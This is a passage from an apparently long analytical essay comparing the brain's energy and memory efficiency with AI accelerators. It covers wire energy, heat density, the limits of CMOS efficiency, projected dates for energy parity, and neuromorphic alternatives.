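Sending signals as light would avoid having to charge a wire, but converting them to light and back also uses energy. Cannell cites an optical link that uses 5 picojoules per bit. A wire that uses 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre needs less energy than the optical link for distances under 5 centimetres, which is as far as most signals travel inside an accelerator.

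### Is the energy of a wire a law of physics?

Cannell thinks that chip wires already use close to the least energy that physics allows. He treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that each tile needs a minimum amount of energy to pass a bit to the next. At one electronvolt per tile, moving a bit one millimetre takes about 100 femtojoules, which he thinks complex error correction could reduce to about 10.

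Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, rejects the model of a wire as a row of tiles that each copy a bit to the next. On a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, he argues, the voltage rises everywhere at almost the same time, so no such copying happens. He attributes the high energy use of present wires to chipmakers running them at the same voltage as transistors. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, because at lower voltages heat pushes too many electrons through it when it is off. A wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to carry a signal clearly above its electrical noise. Energy rises with the square of voltage, so the wires use about 500,000 times as much energy as they would at 0.7 millivolts.

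Byrnes's explanation gives nearly the same figure for present chips as Cannell's, so the match between Cannell's model and real wires is weak evidence for the model. The coaxial cable is better evidence, and it counts against the model. The example comes from a prize contest for technical criticism of Cannell's essay, and the contest's organiser, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, reported the results in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023). One contestant calculated the losses in 100 metres of a commercial cable with one watt of signal at one end. The cable turns 0.906 watts into heat and could carry about 160 billion bits per second, so it loses about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, far below Cannell's lower bound of 10. Gietelink Oldenziel had been sympathetic to Cannell's view and had given a talk on it, but he now thinks the tile model is probably invalid.

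None of this makes present chips use less energy. A rigid coaxial cable saves energy partly by being thick, so it doesn't help when billions of wires have to fit into a small space. Low-voltage wires on a chip would need either a tiny voltage converter at each transistor or a new kind of switch. Byrnes thinks both are sound in principle but says he is "not particularly holding" his breath. The figure of 10 to 100 femtojoules is therefore a fair guide to what people can build now, but not to what physics permits.

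### Flat chips

At a given voltage, designers reduce energy use by shortening the wires between memory and the arithmetic units. The shape of a chip limits how short those wires can be. A processor is a single thin layer of transistors with wiring above it, and its memory connects along its edges. Doubling the length of each side of a square processor makes room for four times as many arithmetic units but only twice as many connections at the edge. Halving the width of the components and wires has the same effect, because four times as many components fit in the same area but only twice as many wires fit along the edge.

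Chips' arithmetic speed has therefore grown faster than the rate at which memory supplies data. Ma and Patterson report that the speed of Nvidia's chips on 64-bit numbers rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid moving data across the chip's edge by putting all the memory on the processor. They filled very large chips with static memory (SRAM), the fast type that processors use for data they need immediately. But SRAM takes six transistors per bit, and Olin-Ammentorp notes that its cells have hardly shrunk in recent chip generations. Language models soon became too large for this memory, and both companies had to add separate memory chips.

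Those separate chips hold dynamic memory (DRAM), which is denser and slower. HBM already stacks up to 16 layers of it, so computer memory is no longer strictly flat. The bottleneck is moving data out of the stack. In Rubin, each HBM4 stack holds 36 gigabytes and has 2,048 pins, so about 140 million bits must pass through each pin one at a time. In a brain, stored values don't have to leave their synapses, so the whole volume of tissue can work at the same time.

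DRAM density is also growing more slowly. The capacity of a chip used to quadruple every three to six years. Ma and Patterson expect the latest quadrupling, from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014, to take more than ten years.

### Heat

The obvious remedy is to build processors in many layers with memory in between. Heat is what prevents it. A block of material produces heat throughout its volume but loses it through its surface. For a cube with sides of length L that produces q watts per cubic centimetre, the heat through each square centimetre of surface is

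qL³ ÷ 6L² = qL ÷ 6

so a cube twice as wide has to push twice as much heat through each part of its surface.

| | Watts per cubic centimetre |
|---|---|
| Brain | 0.015 |
| Whole Vera Rubin rack | 0.14 |
| Silicon of an H100 processor | more than 350 |

The last figure is a cautious estimate, because it assumes that only half of the accelerator's 700 watts arise in the processor's silicon, which takes up less than a cubic centimetre. Even with that assumption, the silicon produces over 20,000 times as much heat per cubic centimetre as a brain. A solid, brain-sized block of it would give off more than 450 kilowatts, twice as much as the whole rack.

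A single layer of circuitry is easier to cool because heat can escape across its whole surface. Cannell estimates that a 2021 accelerator produces nearly 100 watts per square centimetre, which a metal plate with coolant running through it can carry away. If ten such layers were stacked, 1,000 watts would have to leave through the same square centimetre, and heat from the inner layers would have to pass through the outer ones first. To stay at the original 100 watts, the designer would have to run each layer at a tenth of its power.

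Heat also limits how tightly memory chips can be packed if they work at full speed. One HBM stack uses about 40 watts in a tenth of a cubic centimetre, or 400 watts per cubic centimetre. Filling the brain's volume of 1.3 litres with these stacks would provide more memory than most estimates for the brain, but would produce about 520 kilowatts of heat.

Ma and Patterson suggest that stacked processors could run at a low clock speed and low voltage. When a language model writes for only a few users, fast processors spend most of their time waiting for weights anyway. Running at a lower speed and voltage would make a stacked chip somewhat more like a brain.

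### How the brain keeps its power low

The brain produces so little heat that it can compute throughout its volume. Four features account for most of this.

Synapses store the weights where the neurons use them, so only impulses have to travel. A brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many synapses as neurons. A computer that keeps its weights in separate memory has to move a weight for each synapse, whereas a brain sends one signal per neuron, which the axon's branches distribute.

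Impulses are also rare. Cannell estimates that the brain has about a million kilometres of axons and dendrites, which carry an average of ten bits per second. Suppose they used as much energy as the wires in a chip:

10¹² millimetres × 10 bits per second × 100 femtojoules = 1 watt

The brain could therefore easily stay within 20 watts even if its wiring were no more energy-efficient than a chip's. In an accelerator, by contrast, about half of the transistors switch in each cycle, and there are a billion cycles a second.

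The brain's signals also have a low voltage, about 70 millivolts, compared with 500 to 1,000 in a chip. The lower voltage alone cuts energy use by a factor of 50 to 200 for the same capacitance. At 70 millivolts, heat makes individual charged particles unreliable, with an error rate of at least 6% by Cannell's estimate. A synapse compensates by using many of them. A precision of β bits requires about 2²ᵝ particles, so eight bits require about 65,000. That is close to the roughly 100,000 ions that cross the membrane in a typical synaptic event. The energy comes to about one femtojoule per event, or between 0.1 and 1 watt for the whole brain.

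Finally, the brain is slow, which saves power because a circuit's power use rises in proportion to how often it operates. Cannell calculates that an artificial brain with the same number of synapses would use about 10 watts at the brain's top rate of 1,000 steps a second, 10 kilowatts at a million steps a second, and 10 megawatts at a billion. He thinks slowness lets the brain have so many synapses on so little power. He doesn't think the brain has to be slow, since an electronic circuit could switch about a thousand times faster than a neuron even at the brain's voltage.

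### Speed or memory

Cannell generalises this into a trade-off. At a fixed power, a machine can move only so much data each second. That total is

bytes moved per second = bytes of memory × average uses of each byte per second

so a machine can use a large memory slowly or a small memory quickly. With about 10 watts, Cannell thinks, either design could move roughly 10¹⁴ bytes per second. The brain spreads this over about 10¹⁴ bytes, which it uses once a second on average. A processor running at a billion cycles a second would have only about 10⁸ bytes to work with. The H100 fits this description fairly well: the memory closest to its arithmetic units, 34 megabytes of registers and 50 of shared memory, comes to about 10⁸ bytes.

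Engineers make the same choice when they buy memory. The table uses Ma and Patterson's rough figures to show how much power it would take to hold 59 terabytes, the low estimate for all of a brain's synapses.

| Type of memory | Capacity of one unit | Time to read all of it | Power for 59 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 stack | 48 gigabytes | 0.03 seconds | 49 kilowatts |
| Ordinary server memory (DDR5) | 64 gigabytes | 1.3 seconds | 11 kilowatts |
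| Flash storage card | 4,096 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 0.7 kilowatts |

Flash memory cards could hold a brain's worth of data in a small cabinet, but a machine that needs 17 minutes to read all its memory cannot respond as quickly as a brain.

Cannell argues that a large, slow memory is better for anything that learns, because a learner has to keep at least a record of its experience. He supposes that a person takes in about one view of the world every fifth of a second, or 10 billion over 64 years. If each view compresses to 100,000 bits, the lifetime total is 10¹⁵ bits, which is also his estimate of what the synapses hold. He doubts that this is a coincidence. But people forget nearly everything they see, and his guess about compression could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so the match is weak evidence that the two numbers are related.

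In 2021, a single accelerator could do about enough arithmetic for a brain, by Cannell's estimate, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. Running one artificial brain would therefore have taken about 1,000 accelerators just to hold it, and together they could have done enough arithmetic for 1,000 copies.

Newer hardware has changed this less than one might expect. Holding Cannell's 10¹⁵ bits in HBM takes six Vera Rubin racks. The racks can read all of the bits about 67 times a second, close to the 100 steps a second he assumes for a brain. One copy would use less than 1% of the racks' peak 4-bit arithmetic, so they could run about 500 copies at once.

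| | One mind on six racks | 500 copies on six racks, for each copy | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 9,900 litres | 20 litres | 1.3 litres |
| Power | 1,400 kilowatts | 2.7 kilowatts | 20 watts |

If 500 copies share one set of weights, the gap in size falls from a factor of about 7,600 to about 15. These are best-case figures because they assume the chips reach their peak speed. Each copy also needs its own record of its neurons' activity. At one byte for each of 86 billion neurons, 500 copies would need another 43 terabytes. Learning is a bigger problem, because copies can share weights only while the weights stay the same. A copy that changes its weights as it learns, as a brain does, needs its own set.

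An owner who wanted one fast mind instead of many copies could spread the weights over 60 racks. Each chip would then have a tenth as much to read, so the machine could in principle read all its weights 670 times a second. But nine-tenths of its memory would be empty, and the mind would take up ten times as much space.

### Objections

Pumped coolant weakens the argument that heat limits how small a brain can be. Cannell calculates that a brain a tenth as wide, with the same power, would reach about 1,180 kelvin, but he assumes that it loses heat only by radiating from its own surface. Neither chips nor brains cool that way. One reader of his essay pointed out that a fluid can carry heat from a small source to a large radiator. Blood carries the brain's heat to the skin, which serves as the radiator.

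Cannell estimates that a brain could be 10 to 100 times smaller in each direction before the size of molecules became a limit. At a tenth of its width, it would take up 1.3 cubic centimetres. If it still used 20 watts, it would give off about 3.5 watts per square centimetre of surface, a small fraction of what present cooling plates handle. So a machine that used as little energy as a brain could be much smaller than a brain. Heat keeps computers large because they use so much more energy for the same work, so a large improvement in energy efficiency would remove much of the size problem.

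Coolant helps today's chips only up to a point, because it needs room to flow. Removing 227 kilowatts from a Vera Rubin rack takes about 5.4 litres of water per second if the water warms by 10 degrees. The solid block of H100 silicon described above would need twice that flow through a space of 1.3 litres, and channels for the water would displace much of the silicon.

Ruch, Brunschwiler and colleagues, who worked on denser packaging for computers, hoped that a machine with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would eventually fit into the space of a desktop PC. The fastest supercomputer at the time was only eight times as fast. A Vera Rubin rack does 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on the 64-bit numbers that supercomputers use, so 10¹⁵ FLOP/s still takes up about 690 litres. On 16-bit numbers, a single Rubin chip exceeds 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

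Byrnes raises a different objection in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. A mind stores far less than its synapses could hold, and it also may not need to search all of its memory at once. He imagines someone who looks at a painting and doesn't notice that it resembles a drawing a friend made of him in school, but sees the resemblance immediately when the friend mentions the drawing. If his brain compared everything he saw with everything he remembered, he wouldn't have needed the hint. Most memories therefore seem to go unused until something prompts them, and a computer could keep such memories in slow, compact storage.

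Cannell replied, by Byrnes's account, that storing a brain's knowledge in less memory would take more computation. Byrnes checked this against GPT-3, which he estimated does about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP to process and learn from one token. If a thought uses a tenth of the cortex for 0.3 seconds, running at a tenth of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, it takes 3 × 10¹² FLOP, ten times as much. So GPT-3 stores its knowledge more compactly and doesn't seem to need more computation to do so. This is a reasonable answer to Cannell if a token is comparable to a thought, which Byrnes calls only a vague analogy.

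The disagreement over how much memory is needed affects the size of the gap more than any detail of the hardware. At 45 gigabytes per litre of rack, Byrnes's 100 gigabytes would take up about 2.2 litres, while a full set of synaptic weights would take up 1,300 to 13,000 litres.

A machine might not have to replace all of the brain. Blood vessels and supporting cells take up some of the brain's volume, and some neurons handle jobs, such as smell, that a machine might not need. Byrnes guesses that leaving out those jobs would save about a factor of two. He also thinks the cerebellum, which contains a large share of the brain's neurons, exists mainly to compensate for slow signals, a problem electronics doesn't have. These savings are small compared with a thousandfold gap in memory.

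Counting the rest of the body makes a bigger difference. The rack's volume includes power supplies and coolant pipes, so the fairest comparison may be with a whole adult body, which takes up about 70 litres. The rack's memory per litre is then about 20 to 190 times lower, rather than 1,000 to 10,000 times lower. However, that comparison would also have to include the volume of the cooling towers and power station that serve the rack.

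## How much further can silicon chips improve?

Computers are large mainly because they use so much energy per operation, so how much further that energy can be reduced matters for both energy parity and size parity. Physics sets a lower limit on the energy per operation, but the limits of present transistors and wires are much closer to what chips use today.

### The least energy for one bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit must release heat. After the erasure, the circuit is in the same state whether the bit was a zero or a one, so the lost information has to end up in the random motion of the surroundings. The least heat this can release is

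E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, 300 kelvin, this Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or about 0.003 attojoules (an attojoule is 10⁻¹⁸ joules).

A working chip has to stay well above this limit, because heat also makes switches fail. An energy barrier holds each switch in its state, and random thermal motion sometimes pushes an electron over it. In the simplest model, the chance of this is e^(−E/kT) for a barrier of height E. *Brain Efficiency* points out that at the Landauer limit the chance is one half, so the switch stores nothing useful. The next table applies the formula to a chip like the H100, which has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, assuming that a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle.

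| Energy per switch | Attojoules | Chance of an error | Errors in the whole chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| kT ln 2 | 0.003 | 1 in 2 | constant |
| 40 kT | 0.17 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | about 60 a second |
| 60 kT | 0.25 | 9 × 10⁻²⁷ | about four a year |
| 100 kT | 0.41 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | practically none |

*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical minimum energy for reliable logic at about 100 kT, or 0.4 attojoules. Neural networks tolerate some errors, so a chip that ran only neural networks could use somewhat less. In the paper's simulations, today's best transistors use 30 to 50 attojoules per switch, which is about 100 times the practical minimum and more than 10,000 times the Landauer limit.

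### A ceiling for ordinary chips

An arithmetic operation takes many switches, and the signals also have to travel along wires. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, combined these costs to estimate the most work per joule that CMOS, the transistor technology of nearly all present chips, could ever do:

energy per FLOP = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

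Q is the energy per switch and N is the number of switches per operation. The second term is the energy for wires, assuming each switch charges one wire. C is the capacitance per metre of wire, L is the average wire length and V is the voltage.

| | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (Q) | 0.03 attojoules | 1 attojoule |
| Switches per operation (N) | 30 | 3,000 |
| Capacitance per metre of wire (C) | 20 picofarads | 200 picofarads |
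| Average wire length (L) | 12.5 nanometres | 190 nanometres |
| Voltage (V) | 0.1 volts | 0.6 volts |

The best case for N comes from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. This circuit needs about 300 transistors, and typically a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in each cycle, so N would be 30. Real chips also need transistors to control the arithmetic. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 has about ten times as many transistors per operation as its multipliers alone would need. If all of those switched every time, N would be 3,000.

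Leakage turned out not to matter, because newer transistors leak so little current that all those in an H100 would together waste about 0.01 watts. In these transistors, the gate, which switches the current, wraps around a raised fin of silicon. If each transistor instead leaked 10 billionths of an ampere, as some older types do, the chip would waste about 520 watts.

Ho and colleagues then drew random values from these ranges many times. Their central result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit FLOP per joule, with a typical error of a factor of five in either direction. The work needed for multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so the limit for 16-bit numbers is 16 times lower, at 2.9 × 10¹⁴. The H100 achieves 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, which leaves room for a 200-fold improvement. In a summary of the paper, they give the range as 50 to 1,000 times.

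The central figure may also be off by a factor of a few because the paper's range for wires matches a calculation that uses V where the formula has V². Correcting this would raise the ceiling, though probably by less than the typical error.

More seriously, the model covers only the wires within the arithmetic circuits. Reading a 4-bit weight from HBM takes about 12 picojoules, at the 3 picojoules per bit given earlier. A chip at the ceiling could do 56,000 operations with that energy. If a chip reads each weight from HBM for only one multiplication and one addition, it cannot do more than 1.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, however efficient its arithmetic becomes.

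The ceiling would still allow far larger AI systems than today's. Ho and colleagues calculate that a chip at the 16-bit ceiling could do about 10³⁵ operations with the energy the world used in 2021. That is about 10 billion times the computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

### How much of the room is gone

Chips have achieved only a small part of this possible improvement since 2022. The table compares the ceiling with the peak speed per watt of Nvidia's chips.

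| Number format | Ceiling | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | Room left above Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 290 | 1.4 | 1.7 to 2.2 | 130 to 170 times |
| 8-bit | 1,200 | 2.9 | 8 to 10 | 120 to 150 times |
| 4-bit | 4,700 | – | 15 to 19 | 240 to 310 times |

*Trillions of operations per joule.*

The speed of this progress depends on the number format. Ho and colleagues cite a finding that the energy efficiency of GPUs on 32-bit numbers doubled about every 2.7 years over a 15-year period. At that rate, efficiency would have risen 2.8-fold between 2022 and 2026. Rubin is 2.7 to 3.5 times as efficient as the H100 on 8-bit numbers, which fits the trend, but only 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia designed Rubin mainly for numbers with few bits, so the 16-bit result probably understates how much the underlying technology improved, and the 8-bit result may overstate it.

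Progress used to be faster. Between 1946 and 2000, the number of operations that computers in general could do per joule doubled every 1.5 years.

### What the next chips can add

Smaller transistors will contribute little. In its 2022 edition, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry forecast, expected the spacing between neighbouring transistor gates to shrink only from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037. It expected no reduction in the capacitance of wires, and a voltage of 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 now. If wires shorten in proportion to the gate spacing, the energy to charge one falls to

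(38 ÷ 48) × (0.6 ÷ 0.7)² = 0.58

of its present value. That is a 1.7-fold improvement in 15 years, whereas a doubling every 2.7 years would give a 47-fold improvement. Nearly all the progress would have to come from better designs.

Lowering the voltage would help most, because energy use depends on its square, but voltage has hardly fallen since Dennard scaling ended. Even an ideal transistor of the present type needs 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold. In theory, circuits could work at 36 millivolts, but a transistor would then carry only four times as much current when on as when off. Engineers who tested lower voltages found that circuits used the least energy at about 0.2 volts. Below that, each operation takes so long that the energy lost to leakage outweighs the saving. Other researchers think practical chips need at least 0.5 volts, 0.2 to keep leakage low and 0.3 to drive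 enough current.

These figures allow a more cautious estimate than the ceiling of Ho and colleagues. Even their worst case assumes that a switch will use only 1 attojoule, 30 to 50 times less than in today's best transistors. Mamaluy and colleagues calculate that such a transistor's gate has a capacitance of 64 attofarads. At the roadmap's 0.6 volts, it would use 23 attojoules per switch, and 190 nanometres of ordinary wire would use another 14. A 4-bit operation that takes 300 switches would then use about 11,000 attojoules, so the chip would do 9 × 10¹³ operations per joule. That is about five times Rubin's peak and a fiftieth of Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the ceiling.

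The number of switches per operation is the least certain part of this estimate. At present voltages, Rubin's peak efficiency corresponds to about 900, so the estimate already assumes that designers cut the number to about 300. If they reached the minimum of 30, the estimate would be ten times higher.

Chipmakers can fit more into a chip without shrinking everything. In the newest transistors, the gate surrounds all sides of the channel that carries the current, so it controls leakage better. A later design, now planned, would stack the two complementary types of transistor in CMOS instead of placing them side by side. This would save area, but each switch would still have to charge its gate and wires.

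Stacking memory directly on the processor could save much more energy. Moving a bit 3 centimetres from an HBM stack takes about 3 picojoules, while moving one a tenth of a millimetre from a layer above would take about 0.01. The memory cells would still need energy, and the heat problem described earlier limits how much power the processor underneath can use. Optical links help with long connections between chips and racks.

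The SRAM cells used for on-chip memory have hardly shrunk in recent chip generations, because the six transistors in each cell have to match closely and small differences between them matter more as the transistors get smaller. Adding arithmetic units also requires more SRAM to supply them with data, so memory takes up a growing share of the chip. Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, claims that memory already takes up almost the whole area. He argues that a chip for 10 exaflops (10¹⁹ FLOP/s) would be easy to design, but that memory could not supply it with enough data.

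### When could chips reach energy parity?

To do 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, on 20 watts, a computer has to do 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. For 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it has to do 5 × 10¹⁵, slightly more than the central ceiling. AI hardware in 2026 does roughly 10¹² in sustained use, by Sharma's estimate. If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, the time required is

years = 2.7 × log₂(efficiency needed ÷ present efficiency)

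Under the central estimate, efficiency has to rise 50-fold, which takes 5.6 doublings, or about 15 years. The table also covers the case where progress is half as fast.

| Brain estimate | FLOP per joule needed | Improvement needed | Doubling every 2.7 years | Doubling every 5.4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹² | 5 times | 6 years (2033) | 13 years (2039) |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹³ | 50 times | 15 years (2042) | 30 years (2057) |
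| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 5,000 times | 33 years (2060) | 66 years (2093) |

Silicon chips may never reach the last row. Under the model of Ho and colleagues, CMOS has about an even chance of ever reaching 5 × 10¹⁵. Under the more cautious estimate above, chips would fall short of it by a factor of about 50. The middle row looks physically possible under both estimates, but under the cautious one the chip would have to sustain more than half of its peak efficiency.

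The slower rate is the safer assumption for the 2030s, because much of the past improvement came from smaller transistors and shorter numbers. The roadmap projects little further shrinking of transistors, and chips already use numbers as short as 4 bits.

The estimate also depends on the starting point. A B200 running the Qwen 3 32B model described earlier did only 0.42 × 10¹² operations per joule, and starting from there would add more than three years. But if software could keep Rubin at its 4-bit peak all the time, efficiency would have to rise only threefold, which would take four years instead of 15.

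These dates apply to a machine that uses each weight many times after fetching it. At 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, an operation takes 0.02 picojoules, so one fetch from HBM takes as much energy as 600 operations. A machine that runs one mind for one owner cannot spread that energy over many users, so it would reach energy parity only if its memory were much closer to its arithmetic units.

The US Department of Energy has a more ambitious roadmap, which according to Mamaluy and colleagues calls for a 100-fold improvement in the energy efficiency of microelectronics within a decade and 1,000-fold within two. Efficiency would have to double every 1.5 years in the first decade, as it did in the decades before 2000, and AI chips that kept that pace would reach the middle row around 2035. But Mamaluy and colleagues don't think better digital switches alone can bring AI chips to the roadmap's target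 energy levels, because each multiplication and addition takes thousands of switching events.

### Has progress already stopped?

In December 2025, two specialists in running AI efficiently disagreed about whether chips were still improving. Tim Dettmers, known for methods of storing a model's weights in fewer bits, argued that GPUs would "no longer improve meaningfully". He thought their performance relative to cost had peaked around 2018. Since then, he wrote, designers had relied on features that each help only once: 16-bit numbers, circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, HBM, special hardware for moving data, 8-bit numbers and then 4-bit numbers. He expected further changes of number format either to save memory but slow the arithmetic, or to speed up the arithmetic but use more memory. He also expected improvements in how racks connect their chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

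He therefore thought AI models had only one or two years of scaling left. Each equal step in a model's performance takes several times as much computing as the step before. Companies could afford this without exponential growth in spending while chips were improving exponentially, but without better chips, their costs would grow exponentially.

Dan Fu replied a week later. He leads work on kernels, the low-level programs that run on accelerators, at the cloud company Together AI. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argued that leading training runs often used only about 20% of the chips' available FLOP, and inference often less than 10%. He also called models a lagging indicator, because those in use at the time had been trained on older hardware. Companies had yet to show what they could do with clusters of 100,000 or more of the latest chips.

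The chips of 2026 support Dettmers on 16-bit numbers, where Rubin does no more work per joule than the B200, but contradict him on 4-bit numbers, where work per joule rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.9 in two years. The B200 already used 4-bit numbers, so this gain did not come from switching to a shorter format, and it roughly matches the long-term trend. These figures test his claim only indirectly, because he was writing about performance for the money.

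Chips do have the unused capacity Fu describes, but it is limited. Going from 20% to full use would give five times as much computing from the same chip, equal to about six years of chip improvement at the usual rate, but no program reaches 100%. Low use during inference is even harder to fix with software, because memory speed limits a chip that serves few users at a time.

His point about the delay between chips and models has held up better. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, explains why larger models had to wait. Nvidia's older eight-chip servers each have 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes of fast memory that the chips can share, while racks of 72 Blackwell chips each have 14 to 20 terabytes. Nesov expected OpenAI to have enough of these racks to serve a larger flagship model only in mid to late 2026.

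AI models then improved sharply. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scores about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The post links scores below 0.8 with transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity.

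METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). At the new rate, the models improved as much in seven weeks as they previously had in a year.

The data don't show how much of this came from hardware. OpenAI credits mainly long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly the automation of research, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that solving the problem let it apply two years of research at once, using computing power it already had. If so, models had fallen behind the available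 chips, much as Fu described, and the sudden improvement came from catching up rather than from a sudden improvement in the chips.

The size of the jump is also open to question. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test data. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the result. He also notes that the loss barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, although later stages of training made the models much more capable. Pretraining loss does not capture those stages, as Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In December, Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve, which also falls over time.

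Dettmers described the gains from scaling in 2025 as unimpressive and suggested that AI progress might be reaching a plateau, but progress sped up the following year. His limit of one or two years runs until December 2027, and he could still be right that later gains will cost much more. But his case for a plateau depended on gains from chips, algorithms and scale all running short at about the same time, and so far they have not.

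### Is the brain itself near the limit?

Cannell claims in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain works close to the physical limits. If so, chips will have little room to improve after they catch up with it. If the brain instead uses a million times more energy than necessary, chips that caught up with it could keep improving for perhaps another two decades at past rates. An AI that designed better chips might make those improvements much faster.

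Cannell estimates the least power the brain could run on by adding the two figures described earlier, about 1 watt for its wiring and 0.1 to 1 watt for its synapses. He puts the brain's actual power use at about 10 watts, which would be within about a factor of ten of that minimum.

He reaches a similar answer by starting from chips. A GPU from 2021 uses a few hundred electrons for each switch, where in theory one could be enough. After allowing for wires, he concludes that such a chip uses 10 to 100 times the practical minimum energy. He thinks the brain does about as much computing on a thirtieth of the power, which would put it close to the minimum. This argument depends on the estimate that one GPU does as much computing as a brain. If the brain did much less, the brain would be much further from the limit.

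Critics mainly dispute the figure for wires. The coaxial cable example showed that physics allows wires that use less than a hundredth of Cannell's minimum energy, although nobody knows how to put billions of them on a chip. Without the energy for wires, his minimum for the brain falls to the 0.1 to 1 watt for synapses, and the brain would use 10 to 100 times that minimum.

The energy a synapse uses depends on its precision. Cannell assumes that the most precise synapses need eight bits, and each additional bit takes four times as many charged particles. A synapse with five bits, close to the average that researchers have measured, would use 64 times less energy. Cannell replies that the average wouldn't fall nearly that far, because a minority of very precise synapses would use most of the energy. This is a fair point if the brain has such synapses and needs their precision, but nobody has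 shown that it does.

The ceiling of Ho and colleagues gives a different answer. A chip at their 8-bit ceiling could do about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second on 20 watts. Cannell's figures give the brain about 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second. If each event is worth one operation, silicon could eventually do about 200 times as much computing as a brain for the same energy, but only about twice as much if each is worth 100. The brain's distance from the limit is therefore uncertain, because the amount of computing it does is uncertain.

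Dettmers argues that human intelligence has reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman could not take in enough energy to feed two larger brains, her own and her baby's. Even if he is right, this limit comes from how much energy a body can get from food, which doesn't constrain a data centre. The limit also doesn't mean that neurons use the least possible energy for each operation.

The dispute makes little difference to forecasts for the next decade or so. Cannell expected the energy efficiency of existing chip designs to improve less than tenfold after 2021, and on the cautious estimate above, it could improve about another fivefold after Rubin. His critics agree that wires with much lower losses would need components that chipmakers don't yet have.

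## Can other kinds of hardware close the gap?

The CMOS limit described in the previous section applies to ordinary digital chips, which fetch numbers from a separate memory and use thousands of switches to multiply them. Engineers have proposed many other kinds of hardware for running neural networks. The best-documented alternatives beat a GPU on small models or with few users, but their advantage shrinks or disappears when the GPU is busy.

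Carver Mead, a chip designer at the California Institute of Technology, made the classic case for such hardware in *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990). A microprocessor of the time did about 10 million operations per second on one watt, or 10⁻⁷ joules each. Mead assumed that the brain has 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving ten impulses a second. That makes 10¹⁶ operations per second on a few watts, or about 10⁻¹⁶ joules each, so the brain was a billion times as efficient. He expected digital chips to improve by about another factor of 100 before they reached fundamental limits, which would leave the brain 10 million times as efficient.

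Both sides of this comparison now look wrong. The brain uses 300 to 3,000 times as much energy per synaptic event as Mead assumed, by Olin-Ammentorp's figures. Digital chips have also gone far past his limit. The B200 that ran Qwen 3 32B used about 2.4 × 10⁻¹² joules per operation, 1/40,000 of what the 1990 microprocessor used. Part of that gain came from doing simpler operations on shorter numbers.

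Mead's account of where the energy goes has held up better. A digital operation took a million times as much energy as switching one transistor. He attributed a factor of 100 to charging wires and a factor of 10,000 to the number of transistors that switch in each operation. Designers could recover the factor of 100 by keeping data close to where the chip uses it, and Mead raised that estimate to 1,000 in a later paper. To recover the factor of 10,000, they would have to use the physics of the device to do the calculation.

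Mead's example was an artificial retina built by his colleague Misha Mahowald. Each point in its grid connects to six neighbours through resistors, so the voltage there settles at a weighted average of the light nearby. Subtracting this average from the light at the point brings out edges in the image. The circuit computes the average without digital multiplication. He called such systems neuromorphic, a word engineers now also use for digital chips that copy features of the brain.

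### Memory beside each core

IBM's NorthPole is a digital chip with 256 cores, each with 0.75 megabytes of memory beside its arithmetic units. All the weights stay on the chip while a model runs.

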